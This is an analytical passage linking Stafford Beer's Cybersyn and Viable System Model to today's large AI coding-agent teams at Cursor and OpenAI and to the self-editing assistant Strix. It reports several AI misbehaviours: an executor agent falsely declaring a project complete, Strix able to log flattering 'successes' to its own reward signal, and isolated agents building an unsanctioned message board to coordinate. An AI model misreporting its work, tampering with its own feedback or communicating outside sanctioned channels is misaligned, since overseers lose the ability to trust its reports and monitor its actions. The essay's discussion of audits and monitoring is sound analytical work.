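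The network's main achievement came during a strike by truck owners in October 1972. Americas Quarterly reports that 50,000 trucks blockaded the streets of Santiago (other accounts say 40,000), while the government had about 200. Officials used the telex to learn which unions remained loyal, and guided their trucks into the city along open roads. Medina said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* that this was one of the system's most valuable results, although nobody had built it for that purpose.

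The statistician Cosma Shalizi reads Medina's evidence more sceptically. In his notes on *Project Cybersyn*, he argues that only the telex network was of real use to the government, and that officials coordinated the trucks without Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. The telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record. The network did not end the strike, which was called off in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

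Shalizi is right that the strike is poor evidence for the Viable System Model, because any government in that position would have gained from fast messages. But Beer's design mattered indirectly, because it was why many firms had a telex link to Santiago that October.

Chile never completely implemented the system, according to the description of Medina's book by MIT's STS program (2011). The prototype operations room had swivel chairs with control panels in the armrests and a wall of screens, but Americas Quarterly notes that it never moved to the presidential palace as planned. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project less than two years after Beer's first visit. The full loop of figures, alerts and corrections never ran across the whole nationalised sector, so nobody learned whether it could have regulated the sector.

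People also disagreed about whether the project would concentrate power. In January 1973 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that a computer was running Chile, and others warned that a government could use such a system to control its people. Beer answered that he had designed it to distribute power, since firms received their own alerts and had time to act before anyone above them knew.

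The design supports Beer, but Chile's use of the network gives the critics a good argument. During the strike, the government set up command centres that used telex to connect the presidential palace with the shop floor, as KoozArch's *How to Manage a National Economy* (2024) describes. The telex lines that carried figures up could just as easily carry orders down. The firms' independence depended on a waiting period in a program, and whoever controlled the program could have reduced that period to zero. Medina's book also finds little evidence that workers helped to model their own factories, though the government had promised them a part in running industry.

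### Hundreds of agents with one lock

The best-documented large team of AI agents comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from January 2026, describes trials with hundreds of agents at once, and his *Towards self-driving codebases* added detail a month later. The main task was to build a web browser from scratch.

Lin began with agents of equal rank and no orchestrator. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three (one to three in Lin's later account).

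If a task takes ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for four of them, the agents together can finish at most one task every four minutes, however many there are. That is the output of two and a half agents working without waiting, so any agents after the third only lengthen the queue.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the browser as a whole. In Beer's terms, the team had units doing the work and a crude System 2 but no System 3.

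Cursor next separated the roles. In the January account, planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin's February account shows that this was one of several versions:

- A planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and an executor assigned the tasks. The slowest worker held up each cycle, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction could not correct themselves until the next one.
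- The executor took over planning and Lin removed the judge. With so many duties, the executor sometimes slept, did the workers' jobs itself, or announced that the project was complete when it was not.
- In the final version, a root planner hands parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers know nothing about the larger project. Each works on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task.

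Cursor also removed an "integrator" that had checked and merged all the workers' output, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The final design ran for a week without human intervention and reached about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. Lin told Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

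This sequence shows that a tree of planners and workers can keep a very large team busy for a week, but the later versions may have done better for other reasons. Cursor switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 during the project, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models.

### Living with errors

One of Lin's findings is closer to the theory of feedback than to any theory of organisation. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, a single typing error could halt the whole team, because many agents would notice it, leave their own tasks to fix it and overwrite one another's repairs.

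A control engineer would recognise this as too much gain. One controller with a gain of 0.5 would bring the room in the first section smoothly to 20 °C. But if five such controllers act on the same reading at the same moment, their combined gain is 2.5 and the temperature swings more and more widely.

Cursor's solution was to let agents leave small errors for others to fix. Lin reports that the error rate then stayed low and steady. For example, suppose agents repair half of the outstanding errors every hour and then introduce 100 new ones. The total settles at 200 rather than zero, where agents repair as many errors as they add, just as the room with a leak settled at 18 °C. Lin concluded that such a team needs a separate branch of the code where an agent regularly cleans up a snapshot before release.

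### Outside checks of the browser

Cursor published the code of the browser, FastRender, so other people could test it. On 16 January 2026 a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes reports checking about 100 earlier commits and finding none that compiled cleanly, and points out that Cursor's announcement offered no working version or instructions. Lin, replying as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, acknowledged build errors and said they had been resolved.

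Three days later, Willison followed newly added instructions and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and his own website looked mostly correct, apart from a misplaced icon and some repeated quotation marks. When Lin later showed him the browser, pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off.

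The results of these two checks are compatible. Because Cursor tolerated errors, a random commit may well not compile. At the peak rate, 100 commits would cover only six minutes of work, so the first check could not show that the browser had never compiled. But it did show that Cursor announced the result without the clean-up that its own method required.

A third check, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5 per cent of the systems the firm has measured. The firm estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its parts depended heavily on one another. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but it applied the same scale to thousands of other systems.

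The architecture score is relevant to Simon's idea of near-decomposability. Lin told Willison that few commits conflicted, because the planners divided the work into pieces that barely overlapped. Yet the finished parts depended heavily on one another. Two agents can edit different files without a conflict even as each file comes to rely on the other's details, so a low number of conflicts does not show that the boundaries between parts are in the right places.

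A later test showed the weakness in coordination between planners. Cursor asked its old team of agents and a redesigned one to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual, and scored both on a large set of tests hidden from the agents. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the old team had more than 70,000 conflicts in a run where the new one had fewer than 1,000. After four hours, the old team scored between 11 and 77 per cent, depending on the models, and the new one between 73 and 85. Every version of the new team eventually reached 100 per cent.

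In the old design, planners that did not know about one another sometimes built the same thing twice in different ways. In the new one, planners record decisions in shared documents and link the code to them, and a neutral agent resolves conflicts. Cursor also wrote its own version control system, partly because, it says, every change passes through version control, so collisions first become visible there. In cybernetic terms, Cursor moved the sensor to the place with the shortest delay. The comparison is better evidence than the browser project because both teams had the same task and hidden tests, but Cursor changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of each.

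### A million lines at OpenAI

*Harness engineering*, by Ryan Lopopolo, published by OpenAI on 11 February 2026, describes a product for internal use for which the company's Codex agents wrote all the code. In five months they produced about a million lines in some 1,500 accepted batches of changes. Three engineers directed them at first, and seven by the end. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

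Most of the engineers' effort went into feedback loops. An agent could start its own copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance measurements. An instruction such as "start-up must take less than 800 milliseconds" therefore served as a set point, with the performance measurements as the sensor. The agent measured the start-up time, changed the code, restarted the product and measured again. Other agents reviewed the result, and the first agent revised it until they approved it.

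The debate experiments suggest that the reviewers' agreement would mean little on its own, since agents that only exchange opinions do not tend towards the truth. Here the running product and the hundreds of OpenAI employees who used it supplied an outside signal. Engineers added an outer loop that changed how the agents worked. They turned users' bug reports and their own review comments into documentation or automatic checks, and when an agent got stuck, they asked which tool or piece of information it lacked.

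Codex also copied patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. This is positive feedback, and delay makes it worse. If each copy of a bad pattern led to one more every day, one copy on Monday would become 16 by Friday. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand until they could no longer keep pace. They then replaced the manual cleanup with written rules and background agents that regularly looked for violations and proposed small repairs.

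The engineers also had to limit the length of the agent's instructions. One long manual left less room for the task in the agent's context window, and it soon went out of date. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that listed where to find other documents. Another agent looked for documents that no longer matched the code.

Like Cursor, OpenAI let work continue despite some errors. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can inspect, errors are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work. He says the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. He also admits that OpenAI does not know whether the code will stay coherent over several years. Outsiders cannot check this because the product is not public.

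### Where the two designs came from

Neither company names a cybernetic source. Lin writes that Cursor first tried to copy systems from distributed computing and organisational design, and that some of them did not work for agents. In the later article, he says the team preferred observation to assumptions based on human organisations. Cursor arrived at its tree of planners by trying versions and discarding those that failed, so "rediscovery" describes the process best, though imperfectly. The team may have met Simon's or Beer's ideas, without their names, through organisational design.

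Lin goes further and suggests that the resemblance to human software teams is emergent, since nobody trained the models to work this way. This is unconvincing because people at Cursor created the planner and worker roles and wrote their prompts, and the models had learned from a vast amount of text by people who work in such teams.

OpenAI's case seems to draw more on ordinary engineering practice. Lopopolo uses the terms "feedback loops" and "control systems" without explaining them, and automatic tests and performance monitoring were standard tools long before language models. Some of that practice descends from control engineering, so a distant link to cybernetics is likely, but his account gives no reason to trace it to Wiener or Ashby. Böckeler later described practices like these in terms of guides and sensors.

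Both companies chose to tolerate errors, which is some evidence that the policy suits large teams of coding agents. But the companies were not fully independent. Cursor's browser project used OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI engineer discussed the project alongside one from Cursor in Goldman's article for Fortune (2026).

### Agents built on Beer's model

In *Viable Systems* (2026), the software engineer Tim Kellogg uses Beer's model to explain his AI assistant, Strix. Strix remembers past conversations, wakes every two hours to look for something useful to do, and can edit its own instructions. Kellogg counts its tools as System 1; a version history and a lock that limits it to one message at a time as System 2; a spending limit and a list of priorities as System 3; news and messages from outside as System 4; and files that describe its identity and values as System 5.

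Kellogg says he built Strix before he knew about Beer's model. His earlier article, *Strix the Stateful Agent* (2025), describes the same memory files, timers and self-editing without mentioning Beer or cybernetics. He therefore used the model to redescribe a system he had already built, although it may shape what he adds to Strix. He also uses the term System 2 differently from Beer. For Beer, System 2 kept several working units from disturbing one another, while Kellogg includes a single AI model's step-by-step reasoning.

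Kellogg considers System 5 the most important part. He reports that Lumen, a coding agent he uses at work, was active from the start but began to finish projects by itself only after he gave it a set of values. He gives no counts of completed work and no comparison. He could test the claim by removing the values in alternate weeks and having someone else count the projects Lumen finishes.

Kellogg's version of an algedonic signal shows how easily a learning agent can gain control of its own sensor. Strix records its successes, such as popular social media posts or good experiments, in a file that it can add to but not erase. The last seven days of entries appear in its instructions. Kellogg calls this "synthetic dopamine". Strix therefore decides which of its own actions count as successes, and nothing prevents it from adding flattering entries. Kellogg acknowledges that he has had difficulty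 making algedonic signals work.

Beer's audit channel would help here, because it does not rely on the unit's own reports. Kellogg follows the same principle when he recommends checking an agent's logs to see what it did instead of trusting its stated values. But in his 2025 description, Strix writes many of the log entries itself. The version history is a better audit, because Kellogg can compare two versions of a file and see what changed, whatever Strix wrote about it.

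The Strix agent wrote its own page about the model, *VSM*. *VSM* lists the five functions, repetition at every level and algedonic signals, but leaves out the audit channel. It claims that a language model tends to get locked into its own earlier text, and that it can escape by writing down what matters, clearing its working text and starting again. This fits the experiments on goal drift and Cursor's finding that its agents needed periodic fresh starts. Strix's research index lists experiments in support of the agent's ideas, including one in which some families of models fell into repetition and others did not. The agent's description of a "viable" agent is not evidence that it is one, and an agent's reports on its own research need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

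*The System Inside the System*, from Works on My Machine, describes a system that descends more clearly from cybernetics. Its author had already built a simple agent that ran tests and acted on the results. He then read about Beer in Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* and wrote a software library, called vsm, with separate parts for operations, coordination, intelligence, governance and identity. Any tool in the library can be an agent with the same five parts. He used the library to build a coding agent that could read and edit files, which he called the bare minimum of usefulness. He measured nothing, and wondered whether he had over-engineered something a simple script could do.

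In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), Neel Kant argues that most tests of agents stay the same from start to finish, so they cannot show how well an agent balances present efficiency (System 3 in Beer's model) against preparation for change (System 4). He proposes measuring this in Factorio, a video game in which players build automated factories. A researcher could change the goal or cut off a supply in the middle of a game and see how the agent adapts.

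Kant's paper is a position paper, so it shows only that Beer's model can suggest a test. His version of requisite variety also differs from Ashby's. It requires that the system be able to handle every situation that arises, which is close to a definition of coping, so unlike Ashby's law it cannot rule out control before anyone runs the system. Still, the game could provide the test that Beer's model has lacked. Two teams could have the same AI models and budget, but one agent on the first team would only watch for changes, while its counterpart on the second did ordinary work. If Beer was right, the first team should produce somewhat less while conditions are steady and recover faster after a disruption.

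### Channels that nobody designed

Agents can also coordinate in unplanned ways. Cursor's workers exchanged no messages, but they could all see the shared code. Willison asked why the browser contained QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, when other agents were writing one from scratch. Lin believed that an agent had known about the other agents' work and added QuickJS as a stopgap so that it could continue its own. The code served as a blackboard, although Cursor had not set it up as one.

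That episode was harmless, but METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up an unsanctioned message board and used it to work together. This is evidence that agents can coordinate outside the channels their designers provide. An audit of only the official reports and handoffs would miss such coordination.
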